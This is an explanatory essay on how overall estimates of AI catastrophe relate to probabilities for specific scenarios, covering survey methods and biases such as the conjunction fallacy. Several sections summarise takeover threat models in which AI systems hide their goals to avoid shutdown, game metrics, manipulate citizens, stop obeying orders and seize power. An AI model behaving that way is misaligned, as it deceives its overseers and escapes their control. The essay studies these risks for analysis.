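# How confidence in general AI risk relates to confidence in specific risk scenarios

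## The general concern and the scenarios proposed for it

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of either humanity's control over its future or the value of that future. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and in 1951 Alan Turing warned the public to expect intelligent machines to take control eventually, as Vold and Harris recount in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021). Academics wrote little about the matter for decades, but since the 2000s researchers have proposed a growing number of accounts of how such a catastrophe would happen, which are called risk scenarios or threat models.

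A person can, without contradiction, think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely but find each published account of how it would happen unlikely. Similarly, a surveyor can expect a neglected bridge to fail within a few decades but doubt that any given bolt or cable will be the cause.

Several people who have written scenarios hold this view. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019) that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", but added that things would probably go badly anyway if the conditions he described came about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but in its online *Resources for Part II* they grant that a few individually plausible choices are enough to make any one path very improbable. In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the Machine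 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, calls predicting the details of a takeover by artificial superintelligence "a relatively doomed venture" and offers concrete scenarios only as proof that certain kinds of event are possible.

### The claim about misaligned AI, and a wider claim

The general claim about misaligned AI is that developers may build systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, that these systems may become too powerful for people to stop, and that an existential catastrophe may follow. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about the future of AI, has a version that ends with roughly these steps: developers will build or select these systems to be highly competent, the systems will therefore gain the power to achieve their goals, and AIs will then direct most of the future against long-run human welfare. The group lists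 Christiano, Yudkowsky, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as probable supporters. It also lists the objections that AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for people and that greater competence may not defeat every other form of power. Another objection it lists is that the argument appears to apply to corporations as well, so its supporters need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

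People can debate all of these objections without choosing a scenario, because the argument does not specify how AI would destroy humanity. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein reduce the argument to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then classify the ways humanity might survive, each of which requires one of the premises to be false.

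The wider claim is that AI causes an existential catastrophe by some route, possibly one in which every AI system does exactly what its operators want. In *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk, one of which is misaligned AI. The others are totalitarian government made durable by surveillance and autonomous weapons, war between great powers, and a slow erosion of values as competition forces everyone to give up what they care about for power and wealth.

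*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett, uses an even broader definition, which counts any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out an odd consequence. Suppose a nuclear war ruins civilisation in 2050, and nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the full range of human abilities). The war would still count as a catastrophe "due to AI" if a well-behaved AGI would have prevented it. The survey's designers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but conceded that respondents may not have understood the definition that way.

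Anyone who accepts the claim about misaligned AI must accept the wider claim about AI catastrophe, since misalignment is one route to catastrophe, but the reverse does not hold. For example, someone who mainly fears that AI will upset nuclear deterrence may assign a high probability to AI catastrophe and have no particular view about misalignment.

The boundary is blurry in practice. Dafoe thinks misalignment is much more likely if laboratories and countries are racing each other, so international rivalry makes the technical problem worse. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Richard Ngo, who had recently been at OpenAI, observed that speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there were but all separated misuse by humans from misalignment. He proposed dropping even that distinction.

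### Five scenarios

Carlier and colleagues surveyed AI safety and governance researchers about five scenarios, chosen because they were prominent in earlier discussions. Three involve misaligned AI, while the other two, war and misuse, fall only under the wider claim about AI risk.

The oldest of the five scenarios is called "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book. In it, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. In Bostrom's account, the system first becomes able to do most of the work of improving itself, and its abilities then rise very fast in an "intelligence explosion". Next, it secretly develops a plan for its long-term goals, and it may hide its intentions so that its programmers do not shut it down. It acts openly once it is strong enough that it no longer needs to hide. MIRI adds that, while preparing in secret,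 the system might pay someone on the internet to carry out a task without revealing its purpose, and might use biological research to make a lethal virus or tiny self-replicating machines. The survey's label is a little unfortunate, since the book contains many other scenarios.

Christiano did not consider this the most likely form of failure. The first part of *What failure looks like* concerns AI systems that pursue easily measured goals in place of the goals people care about. Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as reducing the number of reported crimes. It works much less well for preventing crime, and machine learning widens the gap. In one of Christiano's examples, a city increasingly hands law enforcement to AI systems that aim to lower complaints and raise the public's sense of security. At first both measures improve for good reasons. Later the systems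 improve them by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Officials notice some of this and correct the measures, but the corrections eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so officials automate that work too. The same thing happens in companies and legislatures, and a country that tries to slow down falls behind its rivals. There is no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and many people get richer in the meantime. The scenario counts as existential, even if nobody dies, because people gradually lose the ability to steer their society.

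The second part of the post is about systems that seek influence. Machine learning searches through a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well in training. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because it has to score well to be deployed. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He thought it might happen often because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is very specific. But training changes systems gradually, so developers might get roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

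In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems spread through the economy by being useful and looking harmless. Occasionally one fails conspicuously, such as an automated corporation that takes its money and runs, and people fix the particular fault. Society comes to depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large number failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack disables some of them. The influence-seekers no longer gain anything by cooperating, so they stop, and each failure sets off others. Afterwards people are left with powerful systems that they cannot remove. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that nothing obeys it. One reader complained that the post's wording led people to overlook force altogether, even though AI systems in control of automated armies could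 simply take what they wanted.

In the survey, "war" means war between human states, not against machines. The scenario comes from Dafoe, who argues that AI could tempt a great power into preventive war by giving one side an extreme advantage in striking first, shifting the balance of power, or supplying new means of destruction. AI could also make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage. For example, a state might be close to fielding an AI system that can locate its rival's nuclear forces. The rival's leaders, expecting to lose their deterrent within months, might attack while they still can, and automated defences on both sides might respond before anyone has time to negotiate. Analysts dispute the premises of this scenario. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race for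 AGI or in the ambiguous period before it arrives, and whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or would mainly give more actors destructive power.

That last possibility is close to the misuse scenario, which the survey takes from Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky reasoned that AI could speed up the development of other, enormously powerful technologies, which authoritarians or terrorists might then use. The blogger Scott Alexander gives examples in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021). In one, terrorists get a biological weapon from a system cleverer than any human and release it. In another, a dictatorship uses AI to predict, monitor and crush dissent so thoroughly that nobody can ever remove the regime. Karnofsky considered the possible damage nearly limitless, though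 he did not want misuse to dominate thinking about AI any more than about other powerful technologies. He distinguished it from what he called accident risks, such as a mismatch between the goal programmers intend and the one they formally specify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, raises a related worry, listing "human takeover" by whoever controls a superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI.

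### Why the list grew

For years there was effectively one scenario, in which machines would become clever enough to improve themselves and would soon far surpass human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues started from this scenario in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom had earlier argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, so everything would depend on the motivations its designers gave it.

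An early critic was the economist Robin Hanson, who debated self-improving AI with Yudkowsky online in late 2008, in exchanges later collected as a book. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski argued that Bostrom's book relied most on the assumption of a sudden jump in one system's capabilities. Without the jump, it is much harder to argue that a single system would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or that people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error. Adamczewski found that some later writers, including Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace, dropped the sudden jump but kept misalignment as the central problem. Others turned to misuse and great-power war, which do not depend on misalignment. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel re-examined the classic arguments in a long interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris. He discussed the "brain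 in a box" picture, in which one system leaps ahead of the world, and the consequences of smoother progress.

Ngo noticed the change from inside the field. At a 2019 conference on AGI, he was struck by how much people's reasons for concern varied, because he had thought of them as parts of one idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, he counted at least six arguments and noted that a person could believe any one of them without believing the others. He also thought that some explanations of the change would be weak evidence against the concern.

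Readers also responded to new scenarios by proposing others. One commented on Christiano's post that no single story, however broad, would clearly capture most of the risk, and added several more, including one in which AI-powered propaganda drives everyone effectively insane. Christiano replied that some of these only worsened the problem he had described, while others were separate problems. He said he wanted to describe failure in a fairly ordinary world so that people could distinguish an objection to the existence of any risk from an objection to an aggravating factor, such as very rapid progress or war.

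Most of this discussion took place on blogs and forums, and it continues there. Posts that link back to *What failure looks like* include "Catastrophe through Chaos" from January 2025 and "The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios" from March 2026. Among academic treatments, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* argues that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI ability. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an overt takeover, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions interact until society crosses a critical threshold. Neither classification fits neatly into the survey's five categories. *AI 2027*, by contrast, is a single detailed narrative that draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more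 than 100 people. Even this narrative has two endings that follow from roughly the same premises.

### Development models and risk models

In his talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, describes what a complete scenario would contain. A threat model combines a development model, which explains how people come to build AGI, with a risk model, which explains how that AGI leads to existential catastrophe. Both must refer to the same kind of AGI.

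Shah gives examples that have only a risk model or only a development model. One familiar threat model concerns a utility maximiser, an agent that always chooses the plan that scores best by a fixed goal. It has a risk model, because power, survival and resources help with almost any goal. But it has no development model, so Shah sees no way to estimate how likely AGI is to resemble such an agent. Large language models and systems that learn by trial and error from rewards have a development model, since both are plausible routes to AGI, but they have no risk model, so nobody can work out which safety measures would help.

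Shah tried to supply both halves in his own proposal. Developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for example because of a pandemic. The AI system uses its general reasoning to adapt and continues to have large effects, but it no longer does what people want. This scenario suggests specific remedies, such as searching in advance for situations where the system adapts badly, or having it fall back on a safe policy when conditions become unfamiliar. Shah still concluded that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either kind of model.

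His division also makes it easier to see which part of a scenario someone rejects. "Superintelligence" and Christiano's influence-seeking scenario have similar risk models, in which a system with unintended goals behaves well until nobody can stop it. Their development models differ, since one system leaps ahead in "Superintelligence" while many systems spread through the economy in Christiano's scenario. Christiano wrote that if progress were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotyped picture, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world. A reader who doesn't believe in the sudden leap can therefore still accept the rest of the scenario. The war and misuse scenarios depend far less on how developers build AI. Dafoe and Karnofsky see the danger in what governments, terrorists and would-be dictators would do with it, and almost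 any method that produced sufficiently powerful systems would give them the means.

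## How overall and scenario probabilities constrain each other

Someone may think a scenario unlikely because they doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe at all, or because they expect the catastrophe to happen another way. A single probability for the scenario does not show which reason applies, so it helps to distinguish three probabilities. The overall probability, which many people call P(doom), is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by any route. A scenario's conditional probability is the chance that it was the cause, given that an AI catastrophe has happened. Its unconditional probability is the chance that it happens at all, which equals the overall probability multiplied by the conditional one.

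Two hypothetical researchers, A and B, both think there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe. If one occurs, A thinks there is a 70% chance that scenario S would be the cause, while B thinks there is only a 10% chance. Their unconditional probabilities for S are therefore 14% and 2%. A third researcher, C, shares A's conditional probability of 70% but puts the overall probability of catastrophe at only 2%, so C's unconditional probability for S is 1.4%.

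| Researcher | Overall probability | Conditional probability of S | Unconditional probability of S | Probability of catastrophe by other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 14% | 6% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| C | 2% | 70% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

If asked only how likely S is, B and C would give almost the same answer, although B considers an AI catastrophe ten times as likely as C does. A and C would give the same answer if asked only for conditional probabilities. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* collected only conditional probabilities, so its results show how respondents divided the risk among scenarios, not how large they thought it was.

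A scenario's conditional probability can also fall while its own probability stays the same. Suppose A learns of another route to catastrophe and raises the overall probability from 20% to 28%. A still gives S a 14% chance, but the probability of S given a catastrophe drops from 70% to 50%.

Writers on AI risk use a second kind of conditional probability, which is easy to confuse with this one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes p(doom), typically the chance of human extinction this century, from the chance of extinction once transformative AI has arrived. Transformative AI here means machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The second probability is conditional on that technology arriving, whereas the conditional probability of S is conditional on a catastrophe having happened and concerns its cause. Two people can reach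 the same overall probability from different views about the technology. If only transformative AI could cause a catastrophe, A might reach 20% by multiplying a 40% chance that it arrives by a 50% chance of disaster afterwards, and B by multiplying 80% by 25%.

### Sums and overlaps

If a list of scenarios covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe, and no two scenarios can happen together, their unconditional probabilities add up to the overall probability of catastrophe. For example, A gives 14% to S and 6% to everything else, which adds up to an overall 20%. Lists of named scenarios rarely cover every case, so surveyors add a category for other scenarios.

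Scenarios need careful definitions to keep them from overlapping. Carlier and colleagues told respondents to exclude from the scenario about easily measured goals any case in which "Superintelligence" or the influence-seeking scenario also occurred. Respondents were also to exclude from misuse anything that happened in a war that AI had helped to cause. Even so, when a reader tried to work out research priorities from the results, one of the survey's designers replied that the scenarios overlapped. The reader thought the overlap was small, especially between the three scenarios about misaligned AI and the two about war and misuse.

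Outcomes can overlap, just as causes can. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and note that these may overlap. For example, if civilisation collapses permanently and its last survivors later die out, adding the probabilities of the three outcomes counts that future more than once.

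When scenarios overlap, the overall probability of catastrophe is at least that of the most likely scenario, because that scenario would itself be a catastrophe. If the list of scenarios is complete, the overall probability is at most the sum of their probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is larger), because adding them counts every catastrophe at least once.

If A decides that two other scenarios, T at 5% and U at 4%, complete the list, the overall probability must be between 14% and 23%. It would be 14% if T and U could happen only as part of S, and 23% if no two of the scenarios could happen together. A's figure of 20% requires enough overlap to account for the three-point difference from 23%. If the three were independent, so that the occurrence of one did not affect the chance of another, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.86 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 78.4%, and the overall probability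 would be 21.6%. A's 20% therefore implies that the scenarios tend to occur together somewhat more often than independent ones would.

People find this kind of multiplication difficult. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two independent catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first figure to 9% improves the overall chance of survival more than raising the second to 80%, because 9% of 40% is 3.6% and 4% of 80% is 3.2%. In the paper's first experiment, 783 people in the United States divided an imaginary $100 million among three disasters to minimize the chance that any of them occurred. On average they spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. The experimenters supplied all the probabilities, so the difficulty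 lay in combining them. The experiment tested spending decisions, but it gives some reason to expect that people's estimates for separate scenarios will not always fit their overall estimate.

Philosophers have an argument for why the overall and scenario estimates should be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the laws of probability as coherence constraints on rational degrees of belief. It cites "Dutch Book" arguments, in which a person who breaks these laws accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose A gave S a probability of 25% while keeping the overall probability at 20%. A would buy a ticket for $25 that pays $100 if S happens, and sell one for $20 that pays $100 if any AI catastrophe happens. These trades leave A down $5. If S happens, the two payouts cancel out. If a different AI catastrophe happens, A owes another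 $100, and if there is none, neither ticket pays. A loses at least $5 in every case. Such bets would be hard to settle after an existential catastrophe, but the argument needs only the prices that A considers fair.

### Adding detail

Under the conjunction rule, two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. When a detail is added to a scenario, both the original scenario and the detail must happen, so the probability can fall or stay the same but never rise. People often break this rule in experiments, because a detailed story can seem more believable than a bare one.

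Suppose S is the scenario in which misaligned AI systems seize control from governments, and A gives it a probability of 14%. A thinks there is an even chance that, if this happens, the systems will seize control by taking over automated armies, so the scenario with that detail has a probability of 7%. If we add that a war between states sets off the takeover, and A gives that an even chance too, the probability falls to 3.5%. Adding that the takeover happens before 2040, again with an even chance, lowers it to 1.75%.

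A's overall probability is still 20%, and S as first described still has a probability of 14%. The three details, each of which can be true or false, divide S into eight versions whose probabilities average 1.75%. This is how Christiano, or Yudkowsky and Soares, can call every precise path to catastrophe improbable and still be very worried. But because of the upper limit on the overall probability, anyone who puts it at 20% and gives no single scenario more than 1% must believe there are at least 20 scenarios, counting ones that nobody has described.

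A detailed story may therefore get a low probability mostly because it is so detailed. This makes it hard to compare two scenarios when one is much more specific than the other. For example, the survey's "Superintelligence" scenario has several specific requirements, while its misuse scenario covers nearly any deliberate misuse by anyone. If B gives "Superintelligence" the lower figure, we may learn little about B's view of rogue AI in general.

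Adding details to a scenario can rightly raise the conditional probability of catastrophe, which is the chance of catastrophe if those details are true. A world in which misaligned systems already command armies is more dangerous than one in which such systems merely exist. But it is also less likely to come about, and the scenario's unconditional probability depends on both the danger and the likelihood of that world.

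Safety engineers draw these relationships as a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of failures. An AND gate means that several failures must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* applies the same distinction to entire models of AI risk. Engineers can use a completed tree to calculate the chance of an accident, but they first need the chances of the individual failures. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, there are few methods for assigning probabilities to AI scenarios, and experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and their probabilities.

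### Ruling a scenario out

Suppose the three researchers learn that S will not happen. The standard way to revise a belief is conditionalization, which means discarding the possibilities that the new information excludes and keeping the others in the same proportions. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, A thinks S happens in 140, a different AI catastrophe happens in 60, and no AI catastrophe happens in 800. Discarding the 140 leaves 860 futures, of which 60 end in catastrophe, so A's overall probability falls from 20% to about 7% (60/860).

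B discards only 20 futures. Another catastrophe happens in 180 of the remaining 980, so B's overall probability falls from 20% to about 18% (0.18/0.98). C's falls from 2% to about 0.6%. A and B began with the same overall probability, but after the same news B's is more than twice A's.

This calculation is right if the researchers learn only that S does not happen. In practice they would probably learn more than that, for example that developers have found a technique that prevents S. A would then have to judge how the 140 futures in which A expected S would turn out instead. If they all turned out well, 60 of the 1,000 futures would still end in catastrophe, and the overall probability would be 6%. If half ended in a different AI catastrophe, the total would be 130 and the overall probability 13%. If all did, the overall probability would stay at 20%. The 7% from conditionalization corresponds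 to about 10 of the 140 futures ending in another catastrophe.

One reason to expect more than 10 is that S may be only the first of several disasters with the same underlying cause. Suppose S is the "Superintelligence" scenario, and A thinks it likely mainly because developers cannot reliably give AI systems the goals they intend. Even if no single system gets far ahead of the rest, developers still have that problem, and many slower systems might later fail in the way Christiano describes. Similarly, curing one fatal disease may add little to a patient's life expectancy if another would have been fatal a year later. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one pathway does not settle the overall risk until someone has examined the alternative routes and their shared vulnerabilities.

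The news could also lower A's figure below 7%. If S is impossible because developers have learned to check a system's goals before deploying it, most other scenarios involving misaligned AI become less likely too. So A needs to know why S will not happen before deciding how reassuring the news is.

### Measuring how far people disagree

Researchers who collect such probabilities from a group usually report an average and a measure of spread. Suppose D and E join the other three, and the five assign S conditional probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 70% and 70%. The median, or middle answer, is 30%, and the mean is 40%.

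The interquartile range is the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list. Here those are the second and fourth answers, 20% and 70%, so the range is 50 percentage points. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the answers from the mean. Here the distances are 30, 20, 10, 30 and 30 points, which average 24. A more extreme answer can increase the mean absolute deviation without changing the interquartile range. If A raised their answer from 70% to 95%, the interquartile range would stay at 50 points, but the mean would rise to 45% and the mean absolute deviation to 30 points.

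It is hard to tell whether a deviation of 24 points is large without something to compare it with. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* offers a benchmark based on extreme polarisation. Respondents fall into equal camps, one for each option, and every camp puts 100% on its own option and nothing on the others. Call the number of camps k. For any given option, a fraction 1/k of the respondents answer 100% and the rest answer zero, so the mean, written as a fraction, is 1/k. The respondents who answered 100% are 1 − 1/k away from the mean, and those who answered zero are 1/k away. Weighting each distance by the share of respondents gives:

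mean absolute deviation = (1/k)(1 − 1/k) + (1 − 1/k)(1/k) = 2(k − 1)/k²

The survey had six options, including "other scenarios". With k = 6, the formula gives 10/36, or about 28 percentage points. This is the maximum average deviation across the six options, given that each respondent's answers must add up to 100%. The deviation for a single option can be higher, up to 50 points if half of the respondents put 100% on it and the other half put 0%. A deviation of 14 points on every option would be about half of the maximum average.

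In the same polarised group, the interquartile range for each option is zero, because five sixths of the respondents give it zero and the 25th and 75th percentiles are therefore both zero. A reader who saw only the interquartile ranges would think the group agreed perfectly.

Averages can hide disagreement. If six researchers each put 75% on a different one of six scenarios and 5% on each of the others, every scenario has a median of 5% and a mean of 16.7%. The scenarios look equally likely, although each researcher has a strong favourite. Six researchers who had no idea which scenario was likeliest, and so gave each one 16.7%, would produce the same means. But the mean absolute deviation would be about 19 points in the first group and zero in the second. The medians in the first group also add up to only 30%, even though each person's answers add up to 100%, so a set of group medians may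 not describe a view that anyone could coherently hold.

Percentage points are also a poor measure of disagreement about very small probabilities. C's overall probability of 2% is 18 points below A's 20%. Someone with an overall probability of 0.002% would be less than two points below C, but would think a catastrophe a thousand times less likely than C does.

### Takeover and extinction

A general outcome and a narrower one can easily be mixed up, as a 2026 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows. Vasco Grilo asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for his unconditional probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris instead put the chance of an AI takeover in that period at about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, about what would follow a takeover.

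In his notes, Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding cases where they gain it through deals with people and largely honour those deals. If a takeover happens, he guesses there is about a 25% chance that it causes human extinction within 300 years. He also guesses that about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, which is an average over outcomes ranging from no deaths to the death of everyone.

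Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance that a takeover happens within ten years and that extinction follows within the next three centuries. This does not answer Grilo's question. When Grilo asked about timing, Greenblatt said he imagined that most deaths would come within a few years but that full extinction might take considerably longer. By the conjunction rule, the chance that a takeover causes extinction within those ten years is at most about 9% on these figures, and it may be much lower. The 9% also combines Shlegeris's estimate of takeover with Greenblatt's estimate of what follows, which Shlegeris had only mostly endorsed.

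Greenblatt reached his 25% by adding up routes to extinction. The largest is industrial expansion, in which AIs build so much so fast that they destroy the conditions people need to live. He gives it a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. AIs that actively want people dead add another 4%. The takeover itself has a 5% chance of causing extinction when industrial expansion does not, which adds about 4%. The total is 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected share of people killed to roughly half.

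The estimate for industrial expansion depends on whether AIs would care about people even slightly, since Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would take only a tiny fraction of their resources. He gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to do so, and an 80% chance that a small motivation would be enough. Both must hold, so the chance that people survive for this reason is 68%. One reader found the framework reasonable but put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%.

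Someone with that reader's doubts could accept Shlegeris's 35% for takeover but think extinction 90% likely after one. Their probability of a takeover followed by extinction would then be about 32%, compared with 9% on Greenblatt's estimate. Greenblatt doubts that even this much disagreement should change what people do, because humanity loses control of its future after a takeover whether or not it goes extinct.

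## How wording and level of detail change the answers

The probabilities people state often break the laws of probability, and the errors go in opposite directions. In experiments, people may rate a detailed story as more likely than the plain event it contains. Splitting an event into parts can raise the total probability people give it, while leaving parts off a list can make people forget them. So when someone's overall probability of AI catastrophe does not fit their probabilities for particular scenarios, either could be wrong.

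### Detailed stories

The best-known experiments are by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. One described a fictional woman, Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. It asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

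Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how well each statement fit Linda, so they tried to make the right answer more obvious. They reworded the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, but 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When another group chose which statement to bet on, 56% made the error. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it. But almost everyone answered correctly when the question left out Linda's personality and called her only a "31-year-old woman".

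A plausible cause can mislead people in the same way. The experimenters told 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of the students, 58% wrongly chose the second answer. When the age described a different, unrelated man, and so no longer helped explain the heart attack, only 29% made the error.

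The test most relevant to AI took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Similarly, the forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption and a 0.36% chance to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

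Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to occur together. The first probability is higher, and it pulls up their estimate of the second. But each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning the invasion may also have reminded some forecasters of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked. In that case, part of the problem was that the other group underestimated the chance of a break.

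Psychologists still dispute what the Linda result means. Some argue that people took "probable" in an everyday sense, such as "believable", and gave reasonable answers to a question the experimenters had not meant to ask. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in a dice game whose instructions never used the word. Students picked a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it came up. Of those playing for real money, 65% picked a longer sequence that contained a shorter one on offer. People make the error much less often when asked for a number of people out of a group. Surveyors might therefore get more consistent answers by asking in how many of 1,000 possible futures a scenario happens, although an AI catastrophe is harder to picture that way than a heart attack.

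These results suggest that readers may overrate a detailed AI scenario in which each step seems to lead naturally to the next. Someone who thinks misaligned systems in command of armies would probably seize power may let that judgement raise their estimate for the whole scenario, including the step where the systems are given command. But this effect depends on the added details seeming to fit. Tversky and Kahneman also described a man called Bill, and respondents thought it less likely that he was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby than that either was true alone. A reader who finds tiny self-replicating machines far-fetched will probably, and rightly, judge a scenario less likely because it includes them.

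Scenarios can also make the general claim look less likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to rate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps above an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. If Christiano is right that every precise path to AI catastrophe is improbable, catastrophe is an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. The same person could then overrate one vivid story and underrate the overall risk.

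### Listing the parts of an event

Eleven years later, Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In their theory, each description has some amount of support, written s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

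P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description, or replacing it with a list of its parts, tends to increase its support. The judged probability of A rather than B therefore rises when a question lists the parts of A and falls when it lists the parts of B. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

Suppose a respondent's support is 1 for "AI causes an existential catastrophe" and 9 for "AI does not cause one", so they give catastrophe a 10% chance. If a survey instead lists misaligned AI, war and misuse, and each has a support of 0.6, the total support for catastrophe is 1.8 and its judged probability is 1.8/10.8, or about 17%. A survey could also list the ways humanity might avoid catastrophe, as Cappelen and Goldstein do. If that raised the support for avoiding it from 9 to 15, the judged probability of catastrophe would drop to 1/16, or about 6%. In both cases, the respondent has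 learned nothing about AI unless the list includes possibilities they had not considered.

The theory also predicts that when people judge several mutually exclusive parts of an event one at a time, their answers will tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole event. The difference could be large for a list as long as the 24 risks considered by one Delphi panel, a group of experts who revise their answers over several rounds. Someone who gave each of 24 non-overlapping risks a 2% chance would be committed to a total of 48%, but might give a lower figure if asked for the total directly. According to Tversky and Koehler, the effect is stronger for judgments of probability than for judgments of frequency.

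The theory does not fit all the evidence. It implies that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which such pairs added up to more than 100% in some cases and less in others. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might therefore not answer 90% if asked for the chance of avoiding one. Surveyors could check this by asking half their sample one question and half the other.

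### What people leave out of "other"

A survey can fix the total by asking people to divide 100% among scenarios, but the choice of scenarios still affects the shares. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named categories (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Some people saw a shortened version with only three of the named categories and "all other problems".

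Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many of the delays were due to each category of problem. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. A person who noticed what was missing from the shortened diagram would have counted those delays under "all other problems". In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compare the share people gave this category with the share it should have received, judging by the answers of similar people who saw the full diagram.

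| Participants who saw a shortened diagram | Categories removed | Share given to "all other" | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

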